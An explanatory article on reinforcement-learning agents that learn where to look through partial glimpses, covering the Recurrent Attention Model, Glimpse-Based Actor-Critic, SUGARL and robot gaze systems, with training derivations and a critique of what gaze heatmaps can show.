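# Learned visual attention in reinforcement-learning agents: how agents choose where to look, and what heatmaps of their gaze show

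## Agents that see only part of each frame

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for what follows, and adjusts itself so that high scores become more frequent. When such a program plays a video game, it usually reads the whole screen at every step. A smaller family of programs uses learned visual attention, which means they read only a limited region of each frame and have to learn where to place that region as well as how to play. Since the program produces a pair of coordinates every time it looks, anyone can plot the coordinates from a game as a heatmap, bright where the program looked often. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these heatmaps as explanations of how the program plays.

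### Reinforcement learning, with Pong as the example

The program that learns is the agent, and the game it acts on is its environment. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory tutorial, describes each step as an exchange: the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent decides what to do. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each situation, or stochastic, with a probability for each action and a random draw among them. The return is the reward added up over a whole run of play, and training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

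J(π) = the average, over many runs, of r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step and r_T is the reward at the last. Many methods also multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that they count for less than immediate ones.

Pong, Atari's version of table tennis, is an example. In the version that the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page documents, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. A side scores when the ball gets past the other side's paddle, and the match ends when one side reaches 21 points. The agent's return is its points minus its opponent's, so it lies between −21 and +21. The frame is 210 pixels high and 160 wide. The agent has six actions, with joystick names such as "left" and "right", although the paddles only move up and down. *GAMEBoT* (2024), a test of how language models reason in games, gives the paddles'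 constant horizontal positions as 20 for the left and 140 for the right.

Four numbers therefore describe the court at any instant: the height of each paddle and the two coordinates of the ball.

### Why a partial view calls for memory

Those four numbers are not enough to play well. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that a single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its velocity, and the best place for the paddle depends on which way the ball is travelling. The frame is an observation, which may leave out parts of the state, the complete description of the game. For an Atari console, the state is the 128 bytes of its working memory.

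A task is partially observable when the agent's observations leave out part of the state. The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a reward for each state and action, a set of possible observations, and a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives only the observation.

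A policy without memory has to respond the same way whenever the observation is the same. If the same image can appear whether the ball is approaching or moving away, a fixed response will be wrong in one of those cases. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an agent tries to walk from an office to a printer, and any deterministic policy without memory takes infinitely many steps on average to get there.

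One remedy is to give the agent several recent frames at once. Hausknecht and Stone checked 49 commonly used Atari games and found none that stayed partially observable once the agent had the last four frames. A recurrent network instead keeps an internal state and updates it at every step. In the general scheme in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each update combines the old state, the last action and the new observation, and the policy uses the updated state instead of the raw observation. Hausknecht and Stone used a long short-term memory (LSTM), a standard recurrent design, and tested it on a version of Pong in which the whole screen went blank at each step with probability one half. It played well while receiving one frame at a time, and individual units in the LSTM came to respond to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. On nine ordinary Atari games, where four frames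 suffice, the LSTM gave no systematic advantage.

An agent that reads only part of each frame, called a glimpse, always has gaps in its input. If it reads only a small square around its own paddle, the ball may be outside that square, and the agent has to rely on where the ball was some frames ago. Unlike the gaps caused by a flickering screen, these gaps depend on where the agent chooses to look.

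Even models that recognize whole images well can struggle to combine partial views. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested ten large multimodal models on images of handwritten digits, shown first whole and then through a 64×64-pixel window on a 224×224 image. The window moved half its own width at a time. The best model, Gemini-3.7-Flash, fell from 98% correct to 75% on single digits, and from 97% to 47% on pairs. Claude-5-Sonnet fell from 94% to 23% on single digits. Poor searching explains only part of the drop. In a further analysis of the digit pairs, the models named both digits correctly only 26% of the time even when they had uncovered more than three-quarters of each.

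### Hard and soft attention

In machine learning, attention refers to mechanisms that give some parts of the input more influence than others. *Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Querido, Sardinha and Melo, 2023) distinguishes two types. Soft attention splits the input into parts and gives each one a weight. The calculation is smooth, so ordinary gradient training can adjust the weights. Hard attention picks a region by a random draw from learned probabilities, then reads the pixels in it. Gradients cannot pass through that draw, so hard attention is usually trained with reinforcement learning.

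Interpreting an agent's gaze depends on whether pixels outside the chosen region can reach the network. Under soft attention they can, because a part of the image with a weight of 0.01 still contributes a little, and the network usually had to read that part to compute the weight. Under hard attention, pixels the network doesn't read cannot affect its decision on that frame.

Some designs fall between seeing the whole frame and seeing only part of it. An agent by Tang and colleagues, which Querido and colleagues class as soft attention, cuts the frame into patches, scores all of them, and passes only the highest-scoring ones to the part that chooses actions. That part never receives the rejected patches, but the scoring step processes every patch. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable model for still images, FoveaTer, which runs the full image through its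 first layers to produce a 14×14 grid of features, then applies its gaze to that grid. A heatmap from such a model shows which areas it emphasized, but the dark areas may also have affected its output.

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists better interpretability among the benefits of attention in general. The claim is strongest for hard attention, because the agent never receives the parts of the frame it doesn't attend to. Even then, this only rules out the unseen parts of the current frame, since what the agent saw in earlier frames can still affect its action through memory.

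### The Recurrent Attention Model

Most of these agents are based on the Recurrent Attention Model (RAM), which Mnih, Heess and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind and described in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014). RAM had forerunners going back to 1991, but Hassler and colleagues credit it as the first systematic deep-learning framework for viewing an image through a sequence of fixations. They also find that current models still consist of the same components.

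At each step, RAM's sensor cuts a glimpse from the current frame around the gaze location, a pair of coordinates that the model chose on the previous step. A small network combines the glimpse's pixels with these coordinates, because the same pixels can mean different things on the left and right of the screen. The recurrent memory then merges the result with information from earlier glimpses. The model computes two outputs from this memory. The location output sets the centre of a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width, from which the model draws its next gaze location. The action output gives a probability for each available move, or for each label if the task is to classify an image.

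The model chooses where to look before the next frame exists, so in a game with a moving ball, every gaze location is partly a prediction of where the ball will be.

The design worked well on still images. Mnih and colleagues trained it on 28×28 handwritten digits with a single 8×8 patch per glimpse. The error rate fell from 42.85% with one glimpse at a random place to 1.29% with six glimpses, about the same as the 1.35% of a plain network that read the entire digit. An 8×8 patch covers the same share of a digit as the window that Toh and colleagues gave to their multimodal models twelve years later. So a window of that size can show enough to recognise a digit, at least for a network that has trained on the task and can move the window directly to any location.

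Mnih and colleagues also tested RAM on a simple game, Catch, a precursor of the later work on Atari. The screen was 24×24 binary pixels. A one-pixel ball fell from the top, bouncing off the sides, and the agent could move a two-pixel paddle left or right along the bottom, or keep it still. Its only guidance was a reward of 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss. The agent's sharpest patch was 6×6 pixels, with two coarser patches around it, so it could locate the ball exactly only when the ball was inside that patch. After 20 million frames of training, the best agent caught the ball about 85% of the time, and a video showed its gaze tracking the ball near the bottom of the screen, although it had not been told to follow the ball.

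That result supports the claim that reward alone can teach an agent where to look, but it is weak evidence for anything more. The figure comes from the best agent in a random search over training settings, and Mnih and colleagues reported no comparison with a Catch player that saw the whole frame or looked at random places.

### The patch pyramid in numbers

RAM's sensor reads several square patches centred on the same point, each twice as wide as the one inside it, and shrinks the larger ones to the pixel dimensions of the smallest. The agent sees a sharp centre and an increasingly blurred surround, roughly as the human eye does. This arrangement is still widely used. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) uses a two-level version, with one sharp crop and one wider, coarser crop, to recognise objects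 in photographs.

Querido and colleagues took the pyramid to Pong with their Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic, an agent that descends from RAM. One of their settings has three patches and a glimpse size of 40, meaning that the sharpest patch is 40 pixels on a side:

| Patch | Side in the frame | Frame pixels covered | Side after shrinking | Frame pixels behind each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpest | 40 | 1,600 | 40 | 1 |
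| Middle | 80 | 6,400 | 40 | 4 |
| Outer | 160 | 25,600 | 40 | 16 |

Each shrunken patch holds 40 × 40 = 1,600 values, so the three patches in a glimpse hold 4,800. That is a seventh of the 210 × 160 = 33,600 values in the full frame. Both figures count one brightness value per pixel. A colour frame, as Farama Foundation's *Environments* page specifies it, has three times as many. But many Atari agents, including Hausknecht and Stone's, first shrink the frame to 84 × 84, or 7,056 values, and the glimpse is only about a third smaller than that.

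With a glimpse size of g, k patches contain k × g² values and span an outer width of g × 2^(k−1) pixels. Each added patch doubles the width of the view and adds only g² values, but it captures less detail at the edges.

A heatmap of this agent's gaze mostly shows which 5% of the frame the agent sees at full sharpness, because the outer patch covers 76% of the frame at low resolution wherever the agent looks. When a patch would overrun the edge of the screen, Querido and colleagues' sensor slides it back inside. The outer patch is 160 pixels wide, the same as the frame, so it always spans the full width and can move only vertically, by at most 50 pixels. *Driving Reinforcement Learning with Models* (2019) cuts the score display out of the Pong frame, which leaves an area of 160×160 pixels, the same size as the outer patch. Querido and colleagues' agent can therefore have more or less the whole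 court in view at once.

The paddles are 120 pixels apart. Neither the sharpest patch nor the middle one can cover both, so an agent that sees both paddles in the same frame must see at least one of them through the coarse outer patch.

### Where an agent looked and why it acted

In Pong, Querido and colleagues found that their best agent kept its gaze slightly above the middle of the screen. They inferred that it picks up the positions of the paddles from its peripheral view, the low-resolution part of the glimpse. The pyramid makes this possible, but an agent that used only the positions of the ball and its own paddle, ignoring the opponent's, could hold its gaze in the same place and produce an identical heatmap.

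A hard-attention agent's gaze should carry information about what it needs, because the agent cannot react to pixels it never read and training rewards it for looking where looking helps. But the agent may not use everything it reads, and a heatmap summed over a whole game loses information such as the order of the looks. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) trained an Atari agent on small patches and compared its gaze with that of human players. In the early stages of a game, the overall maps looked alike but the sequences of looks differed, and the researchers warn that such maps can hide fundamentally different ways of sampling the screen. Readers of gaze heatmaps disagree about how much weight these considerations deserve, and so about whether knowing where an agent looked tells us why it acted.

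## How an agent learns where to look

These agents rarely get labels showing the right place to look in each frame. They learn from a reward, which often arrives long after the look that helped to earn it. Working out which earlier choices deserve credit for a result is called the credit assignment problem. Designers have dealt with it by rewarding gaze for different things, so what a learned gaze means depends on what the agent was rewarded for.

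### Why the crop blocks ordinary training

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backward from the final error through every calculation to find how much a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower that error. Training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For this to work, every calculation has to respond smoothly to small changes.

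A glimpse breaks the chain of derivatives that backpropagation needs. After the agent samples a gaze location, the sensor rounds it to whole pixels and copies a square of the image. Shifting the location by a thousandth of a pixel almost always leaves the crop unchanged, so the derivative is zero. A shift of a whole pixel would bring a new column of pixels into the crop, but the agent never read that column, so it cannot calculate what difference it would have made.

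Mnih and colleagues therefore trained RAM's gaze with REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE only requires calculating how the weights affect the probability of each choice, so it never has to differentiate the crop.

To derive it, let s stand for one complete run of play, including everything the agent saw and chose. With weights θ, this run has probability p(s; θ), and it earns a return R(s). The expected return is a sum over all possible runs:

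J(θ) = Σₛ p(s; θ) R(s)

Changing the weights does not change what a given run earns, only how likely that run is. The gradient ∇ (the list of derivatives with respect to every weight) therefore acts on p alone. Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

∇J(θ) = Σₛ p(s; θ) ∇log p(s; θ) R(s)

This is an average over runs, so the agent can estimate it by playing. The probability of a run is a product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the probabilities of the game's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the game's terms drop out because they do not contain θ. That leaves

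∇J(θ) = average over runs of [ R(s) × Σₜ ∇log π(uₜ | hₜ) ]

where uₜ is the pair of choices at step t, one action and one gaze location, and hₜ is the history up to that point. Backpropagation can supply ∇log π, because that calculation runs only through the network and the glimpses the agent actually took.

When a gaze coordinate l is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and fixed standard deviation σ, the derivative of log π with respect to μ is (l − μ)/σ². Suppose μ is 0.2 and the agent draws 0.5. The update moves μ towards 0.5 if the run then goes better than usual, and away from it if the run goes worse. The agent discovers better places by sometimes looking there by chance, so it could not learn where to look if the distribution had no spread.

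Judging whether a choice turned out "better than usual" requires a baseline, an estimate of the reward that normally follows from that point. Mnih and colleagues subtract this baseline from the reward that came after the choice. The subtraction doesn't change the gradient on average, because ∇log π averages to zero over the agent's own choices, but it can make the gradient estimate much less noisy.

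The signal is still crude, because when the agent wins a rally in Pong, the win reinforces every look and paddle movement in it, including looks at empty corners. Useless looks lose this undeserved credit only over many rallies, because they precede lost points as often as won ones. Image classification is easier for RAM because the training data supply the correct label, while a game doesn't supply the correct joystick action. With the label, ordinary backpropagation can train everything except the location output. Mnih and colleagues also tried letting the model pick from a list of separate locations instead of giving coordinates, but found it difficult to learn a policy over more than 25 of them.

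Some designers avoid the problem by not training the gaze. Eight of the 24 still-image systems that Hassler and colleagues compare have no trained location policy and instead follow a rule, such as looking wherever the model's predictions are most uncertain.

### One step of the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic

An actor-critic agent has an actor, which makes choices, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic of Querido and colleagues has two actors, one for the game and one for the gaze. On an Atari game, each time step goes as follows:

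1. The sensor takes a glimpse of the new frame around the gaze location from the previous step.
2. Convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns, and one further layer turn the patches into 384 numbers, the glimpse features.
3. The action network passes these features to its own LSTM, which has 128 units. From the updated memory, the actor chooses a joystick action and the critic gives its estimate of future reward.
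4. The location network turns the previous gaze location into 256 numbers, joins them to the glimpse features, and passes all 640 to a second LSTM of the same size.
5. Two more layers turn this second memory into the mean of the next gaze location. The last layer keeps each coordinate between −1 and 1.
6. The agent draws the next gaze location from a truncated normal distribution around that mean. This is a bell curve with its tails cut off, and its spread stays fixed throughout training.

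The action network never receives the gaze location. Both of RAM's outputs can use that location, but Querido and colleagues found that their agent did best when the action network received only the glimpse features. If the gaze moves up ten pixels while the ball stays still, the ball appears lower in the glimpse, just as if it had fallen. To tell the two cases apart, the action network needs a fixed landmark in view, such as a wall of the court. A steady gaze could therefore help the agent by keeping its view steady, whatever lies at the centre. This follows from the design, but the experiments did not measure it.

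Querido and colleagues first tried a single LSTM, but the agent performed poorly. Using two also affects how to interpret the agent's gaze, because the choices of where to look and what to do then share only the features of the current glimpse. The location network's memory could track the ball closely while the action network's memory kept little about it. RAM draws both choices from one memory, so its gaze and actions at least start from the same stored information.

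### The training objective, term by term

Querido and colleagues train the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a later relative of REINFORCE that limits how far each update can change a policy. PPO uses an advantage Â, which measures how much better things went after a choice than the critic had predicted. It also computes a ratio r, the probability of the choice under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The term for each policy is the average of

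min( r × Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â )

where "clip" holds r within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the agent gains by making the choice up to 20% more probable, but gains nothing from going further in one update. The full objective, which training maximizes, is

L = L_action + L_location − α L_value + β B

| Term | What it does | Setting for Atari |
|---|---|---|
| L_action | Clipped term for the joystick action | ε = 0.1 |
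| L_location | Clipped term for the gaze location | ε = 0.2 |
| L_value | Squared error of the critic's estimate | α = 0.5 |
| B | Entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the action policy | β = 0.01 |

Both policy terms use the same advantage, so the agent has no separate measure of whether a look was good. A look affects the agent's actions only from the next step onwards, because the current action depends on a glimpse already taken. The advantage can still credit a look for what happens afterwards, because it adds up the critic's later prediction errors. Each error has 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94 times the weight of the one before, so the weight halves after about eleven steps, or about three-quarters of a second at four game frames per step. For rewards further off than that, a look gets credit mostly when the view it provides changes the critic's forecast.

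The entropy bonus applies only to the action policy. Querido and colleagues tried the same bonus for the location policy and saw no improvement. This would be expected, since the entropy of a normal distribution depends on its spread and not on its mean. With the spread fixed, a bonus could act only through the cut-off tails, where it would push the mean gently away from the edges of the frame.

The location policy also learns more slowly. Querido and colleagues list its learning rate, the size of each adjustment, as 3 × 10⁻⁵, about an eighth of the 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ they list for the action policy on Atari. This may be because every shift in gaze changes the images the action network is learning from. Features and gaze adapt to each other. Hassler and colleagues found that still-image models did better when they learned alongside their location policy than when they learned from random locations,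 even if the models trained on random locations were given the learned gaze locations at test time.

Slow learning makes the gaze harder to interpret. A network with small initial weights outputs coordinates near zero, the centre of the frame. If the action network learns to play well with the gaze there, training puts little pressure on the gaze to move. A final gaze near the centre, like the one in Pong, may therefore be partly a result of where it started.

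A single bell curve also restricts what the agent can learn. *Self-supervised pretraining for an iterative image size agnostic vision transformer* (2026), which works with still images, uses a mixture of several bell curves instead, on the grounds that an image often has more than one good place to look.

The same work also rewards each look separately, according to the classifier's confidence after that look, and compares several sequences of looks at the same image. When the gaze location is drawn from a single bell curve, the mean can settle between two useful places. If two small spots are equally rewarding and less than two standard deviations apart, the expected reward has a single peak, at their midpoint. Querido and colleagues set the variance to 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.32. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the frame, as in RAM, that is 25 pixels horizontally,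 so the agent could centre its gaze between two such spots up to 50 pixels apart instead of on either one.

### SUGARL and the penalty for losing track of oneself

*Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (Shang and Ryoo, 2023) added a second reward that scores each view almost immediately. The method, SUGARL, works on top of existing algorithms, and its main Atari version uses a deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN estimates each option's Q-value, the total discounted reward expected to follow from choosing it.

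SUGARL's agent receives a square window of an 84×84 frame and can place it at any of 16 positions on a 4×4 grid. That is fewer than the 25 locations beyond which Mnih and colleagues ran into difficulty. One image encoder feeds two output heads, one with a Q-value for each joystick action and the other with a Q-value for each window position. Training adds the two values together and compares the sum with a shared target:

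Q_action + Q_location → r + γ × (best next Q_action + best next Q_location)

Here γ is the discount factor. Adding the values keeps the number of outputs small. A game with six actions and 16 window positions needs 22 outputs, whereas a single policy over all combinations would need 96. Shang and Ryoo tested such a single policy without the second reward. With a 30×30 window, it scored 0.222 and SUGARL scored 0.810, on a scale where a DQN that sees the full frame scores 1. Because the values are added, the value of a window position for a given view cannot depend on which joystick action the agent takes at the same moment.

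The second reward comes from a separate network that receives two successive views and predicts which action the agent took between them. If it gives the true action aₜ a probability p, the added reward is

r_added = −(1 − p(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁))

and the total reward is r = r_game + β × r_added, where oₜ and oₜ₊₁ are the two views. A confident correct prediction costs the agent almost nothing. If the views show no trace of the agent's own character, the prediction is little better than a guess and the penalty approaches its maximum of β.

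Shang and Ryoo set β to the average reward per step of a reference agent that sees the full frame, or derive it from the highest possible score. At that setting, an agent whose views never revealed its own actions would lose about as much in penalties over a game as the reference agent earns. The penalty is therefore a major part of the training signal for gaze, and it favours views that reveal the agent's actions. In Pong, a window over the agent's own paddle makes its movements easy to infer even when the ball is elsewhere. A SUGARL agent may watch its own character because it needs to see it to play or because doing so avoids the penalty, and its gaze alone doesn't show which.

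The agent also has a short-term memory that pastes the last three windows, including the current one, into their places on one canvas, with newer pixels covering older ones. The agent chooses its action from this whole canvas. A single 50×50 window shows 35% of the frame. Three windows in three different corners would show 84%, though some of the pixels would be up to two steps old.

Shang and Ryoo removed these components in turn, using 50×50 windows and no peripheral view. The scores summarize 26 Atari games, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results:

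| Version | Score (full-frame DQN = 1) |
|---|---|
| Full SUGARL | 0.805 |
| Without the added penalty | 0.421 |
| Without the penalty or the stitched memory | 0.231 |
| Random window positions, with the stitched memory | 0.367 |

Without the penalty, the agent did only slightly better than one with randomly placed windows, so it learned little about where to look from the game score alone. However, these agents trained for only one million steps. The Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic, which trained for up to 15 million steps, learned to win at Pong from the score alone.

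The rise from 0.421 to 0.805 is strong evidence that the penalty helps, but better gaze may not account for the whole gain. The penalty is part of the shared reward, so it also trains the joystick head, and the agent might learn to make movements that are easy to recognize. The penalty also helped when soft actor-critic replaced DQN, with a score at 50×50 of 0.785 with the penalty and 0.504 without it.

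Penalizing poor predictions worked better than rewarding good ones. Shang and Ryoo's explanation is that a penalty cannot raise the total reward above the best possible game score, whereas a bonus gives the agent a source of reward other than game points. Training both heads on the shared reward also mattered. When the heads were trained separately, the agent scored lower than every jointly trained version with a memory on four of five simulated robot tasks, but higher on the simplest, lifting a block.

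Soft actor-critic normally rewards randomness in every choice and tunes the strength of that reward automatically. Automatic tuning worked poorly for gaze. With 30×30 windows, the agent scored 0.358 with automatic tuning and 0.730 with a small fixed setting. An agent rewarded for random looks will spread its gaze more widely than the game requires, so anyone comparing how widely two agents look needs to know whether their training included this reward.

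### Looking where the model is wrong

In *Hard Attention Control By Mutual Information Maximization*, Sahni and Isbell (2021) trained gaze without using the game score. One agent places a small window and another acts in the game. An internal map of the whole scene connects them. One network writes each new view into the map, a second predicts the map's contents at the next step, and a third turns the map back into a picture.

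The aim is to choose the gaze location lₜ that reveals most about the next state sₜ₊₁. Information theory expresses this as mutual information, the uncertainty about the state minus the uncertainty that remains once the location is fixed:

I(sₜ₊₁; lₜ) = H(sₜ₊₁) − H(sₜ₊₁ | lₜ)

Sahni and Isbell set the first term aside, because computing it would mean trying every location on the same frame. For the second, they assume that the true picture differs from the reconstruction by normally distributed errors. Reducing the uncertainty then amounts to reducing the squared error of the next reconstruction. They argue that the agent should look wherever the present error is largest, since that brings the worst part of the map up to date. The window agent's reward is therefore

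½ × Σ (true pixel − reconstructed pixel)²

summed over the pixels in the window, plus a small bonus for randomness. As they acknowledge, this is no longer exactly the mutual information, but it worked better than a closer approximation.

The gaze followed the model's errors as training went on. In a simple grid game, the window first settled on the walls, which were large and produced a lot of error. After about 10,000 training iterations, the map had learned the walls, and the window switched to the agent's character, which appeared in over 70% of glimpses at the peak. After about 20,000 iterations, the window moved to the enemies.

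By then the model could track its own character from the starting position and the actions taken. In one test game at iteration 19,000, the window landed on the character at step 8 and almost never returned to it, yet the reconstruction kept the character's position exactly right. A heatmap from that game would be nearly dark around the one object whose position the agent must always know to play. Under this training signal, bright areas mark what the model could not predict, so a dark area may be irrelevant or may be something the model can already predict well.

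The method produced better maps. In PhysEnv, a game with more varied motion, the window covered 6.25% of the frame. The average squared error per pixel was 0.052 with the surprise-driven gaze, compared with 0.061 for random gaze and 0.083 for a gaze agent that learned from the game's rewards. The acting agent also scored higher with the surprise-driven gaze than with the reward-driven one, though lower than an agent that saw everything. In the grid game, however, which didn't require a detailed picture of the scene, all the gaze methods led to similar scores despite large differences in map quality.

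Looking where the prediction error is largest now does not always make the next error smallest. When something changes at random, seeing it once does not help the agent predict it the next time, so the error and the reward for looking both stay high. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an agent that keeps watching static. Sahni and Isbell acknowledge the problem but leave a remedy to future work. An agent with this flaw could produce a heatmap whose brightest area has no bearing on the game.

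### Looking where it helps the hand

In robotics, the training signal for gaze can be closer to the task. In *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm with a camera that swivels like an eyeball. The arm learns by imitating recorded human demonstrations (behaviour cloning). The eye learns by reinforcement learning, with the accuracy of the arm's predictions as its reward.

Training the eye requires knowing what it would have seen in other directions, so the researchers recorded the demonstrations with a 360° camera, from which a simulator can produce the view in any direction. At each step, the arm's network uses the current view to predict the hand's path. The eye's reward is the negative of the Fréchet distance between the predicted path and the demonstrated one, where Fréchet distance measures how far apart two curves are. The eye gets this reward at every step, without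 waiting for the task to succeed or fail.

Without any examples of where to look, the eye learned to search for a towel, watch it during the grasp, and then turn to the bucket where the towel belonged. Gaze is linked fairly directly to action here, because the eye is rewarded only for views that improve the arm's predictions.

The robot arm does not always need to see the object it reaches for. Kerr and colleagues describe "blind grasping", in which the robot looks left, finds no towel there, and reaches for an average position on the right. The demonstrations contained few towels near the edges of the workspace, so an average position was often a good guess. The view on the left guided the action by showing that the towel was absent, but a heatmap would suggest that something on the left mattered.

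The successor system, *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026), was built for two-armed tasks such as capping a marker, and its gaze training has two phases. In the first, a gaze policy learns to centre a named object, earning less reward the farther its gaze point is from the object. In the second, the researchers freeze that policy and train a small target selector to choose which object to name next. The selector's reward is again the accuracy of the arms' predictions.

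The target selector receives only the positions of the robot's arms and no image. It chooses a new target every 15 frames during training, so the sequence of targets depends on how far the arms have progressed through the task. If an unexpected object appeared on the table, the selector could not respond to it directly. The camera image affects only how the gaze policy finds and follows the chosen object.

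The gaze often moves in a sequence that looks sensible, staying on an object until just after the gripper has grasped it. But during parts of the marker task, the gaze rested on a pencil pouch that the robot was not handling at the time. Hari and colleagues suggest that the pouch served as an anchor because it was always roughly straight ahead in the demonstrations. Their system represents the arms' positions and movements relative to the direction of gaze, so a stationary object can provide a stable reference point.

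Their ablations support the idea that gaze does more than supply sharp pixels. In simulation, removing the sharp central crops made no difference, while expressing movements in fixed coordinates lowered success by about 20 percentage points and eliminated the advantage over a camera that never moved. On the real robot, removing the sharp crops lowered average success from 66.5% to 46.5%. A robot may therefore look at an object to see it in detail, to have a fixed point from which to measure its movements, or both.

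*ActGaze* (2026) reverses the order of training by teaching a robot policy to act before teaching a gaze component where to look. The method alters regions of the image, measures how much each change affects the robot's action, and trains the gaze component to point to the regions with the largest effect. This ties gaze to action more closely than a reward for good performance does, because the training targets come from these counterfactual tests. A final stage uses the learned gaze to adjust the policy's attention. Because this changes the policy, the tests would have to be repeated to establish whether the gaze still points to the regions that most affect the robot's actions.

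## How gaze heatmaps are made and what they count

A gaze heatmap is a histogram laid over the game screen. To make one, researchers first have to decide whether to count each glimpse only at its centre or at every pixel it contains.

### Counting centres and counting pixels

Querido and colleagues count centres. Each time the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic chooses a gaze location, that point gets one count, and the map shows the totals for an episode:

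C(x) = number of steps at which the agent chose location x

Shang and Ryoo count pixels. Each time SUGARL places its window, every pixel inside the window gets one count:

S(p) = number of steps at which pixel p was inside the window

S(p) is the sum of C(x) over all locations x whose window contains p, so a pixel map is a centre map blurred by the shape of the window. An agent that never moved its gaze would produce a dot in a centre map and a solid square in a pixel map.

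A centre map shows where the location policy chose to look, and a pixel map shows what the agent could have seen. Pixel counting suits SUGARL without a peripheral view, because each pixel is either inside the window or hidden. But the pixel map understates the information available to the agent, because SUGARL's stitched memory can keep a pixel in the agent's input for two more steps after the window moves away, while the map counts it only once.

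Pixel counting works less well for the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic, because each glimpse combines patches at three resolutions. In Pong, the large outer patch contains the middle 110 rows of the frame wherever the agent looks, so a map of everything seen at any resolution would show a uniformly bright band across 52% of the frame. A map of only the sharpest patch would change with the gaze, but it would leave out the peripheral view.

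The size of the cells also affects the map. A Pong frame has 33,600 pixels. The agent repeats each action for four frames and chooses one gaze location in that time, so a game of 8,000 frames yields 2,000 looks. If each cell were one pixel, most cells would have a count of zero. A readable map needs larger cells or smoothing, either of which can merge two nearby spots into one.

SUGARL's maps have the opposite problem, since they look more detailed than the data behind them. The agent chooses among 16 window positions, so 16 counts determine all 7,056 pixel values. A list of those counts would hold the same information and be easier to read, because the reader wouldn't have to work out which overlapping squares produced a bright patch.

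### The published maps

In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of descending enemies, the agent looks most often near the middle of the frame, while in Pong it looks most often slightly above the middle. Querido and colleagues describe the two distributions as similar, densest near the centre and sparser further out. They interpret the Space Invaders map as showing that the agent attends to the lower rows of enemies, which it has to destroy first.

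Querido and colleagues show three maps from different points in training on CarRacing, a driving game seen from above. The first is a round cloud, much like those in the Atari games. In the second, from soon afterwards, the gaze locations scatter over many parts of the image. In the third, they gather in one region, and the agent does not look beyond its apparent borders, which are not the edges of the image. The researchers say they could find no plausible reason for this.

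The agent's CarRacing scores also fell after the middle of training, and Querido and colleagues suggest that the odd gaze may be responsible. The timing does little to support this explanation. They label the bordered map as typical of training after the early scatter, so the pattern was present while the scores were still good, and it was also present in their best agent. A bordered gaze might still lower scores in combination with some later change, but the maps alone cannot show that.

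Shang and Ryoo publish pixel maps for four Atari games, all from agents without a peripheral view. In Battlezone, a tank game, the bright areas cover the places where enemies appear and the fixed gunsight in front of the player. In Boxing and Freeway, where more of the action moves around the screen, the maps are broader. Shang and Ryoo describe the gaze in these two games as imperfect tracking of the agent's character or another object of interest.

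### How much of a map is sampling noise

The random draws that help the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic discover better places to look also spread out its heatmap. Let mₜ be the mean that the network supplies at step t, and eₜ the random deviation from it, so that the gaze location is lₜ = mₜ + eₜ. Over a game, the variance of either coordinate is

Var(l) = Var(m) + Var(e) + 2 Cov(m, e)

Each deviation is a fresh draw that averages zero whatever the mean happens to be, so the covariance is zero. If the draws have standard deviation σ, then

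Var(l) = Var(m) + σ²

Only Var(m) describes how the agent moved its gaze in response to the game, since σ² never changes.

Querido and colleagues do not state the range of the coordinates. If it is −1 to 1 across the frame, their listed variance of 0.1 makes σ about 25 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically in an Atari game. If the mean of an agent's gaze distribution never moved from the centre, its looks would form an oval cloud, densest in the middle and sparser further out, with 86% of them inside an ellipse 100 pixels wide and 130 high. They describe the maps for both Pong and Space Invaders as densest in the middle and sparser further out.

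Noise this wide can hide real movements of the gaze, because the variance of the map is the sum of the variances of the noise and the movement. If the mean moves up and down with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, the vertical spread of the map grows from 33 pixels to √(33² + 10²) ≈ 34.5, a change too small to notice by eye. Even if the mean moved as much as the noise, the spread would grow only to 47 pixels.

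The hyperparameter list gives 0.1 as the variance of the noise, but Querido and colleagues refer to a fixed standard deviation when they describe the method, so 0.1 may be the standard deviation instead. If so, the noise would have a standard deviation of only 8 pixels horizontally and 10 or 11 vertically, and a cloud 100 pixels wide would be strong evidence that the agent moved its gaze. The two settings would lead to opposite conclusions about the same heatmap, and the only way to tell which was used is to check the code that produced the maps.

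The code would also show whether the agent was still sampling when the researchers recorded the maps, since some evaluations turn sampling off and use the mean. The first CarRacing map suggests that sampling was on, at least there. A network at the start of training usually gives nearly the same output for every input, so without sampling its gaze would have made a small dot. Querido and colleagues instead describe a circular normal distribution, which is what sampling would produce on CarRacing's square 96×96 frame. Its standard deviation would be about 15 pixels if 0.1 is the variance.

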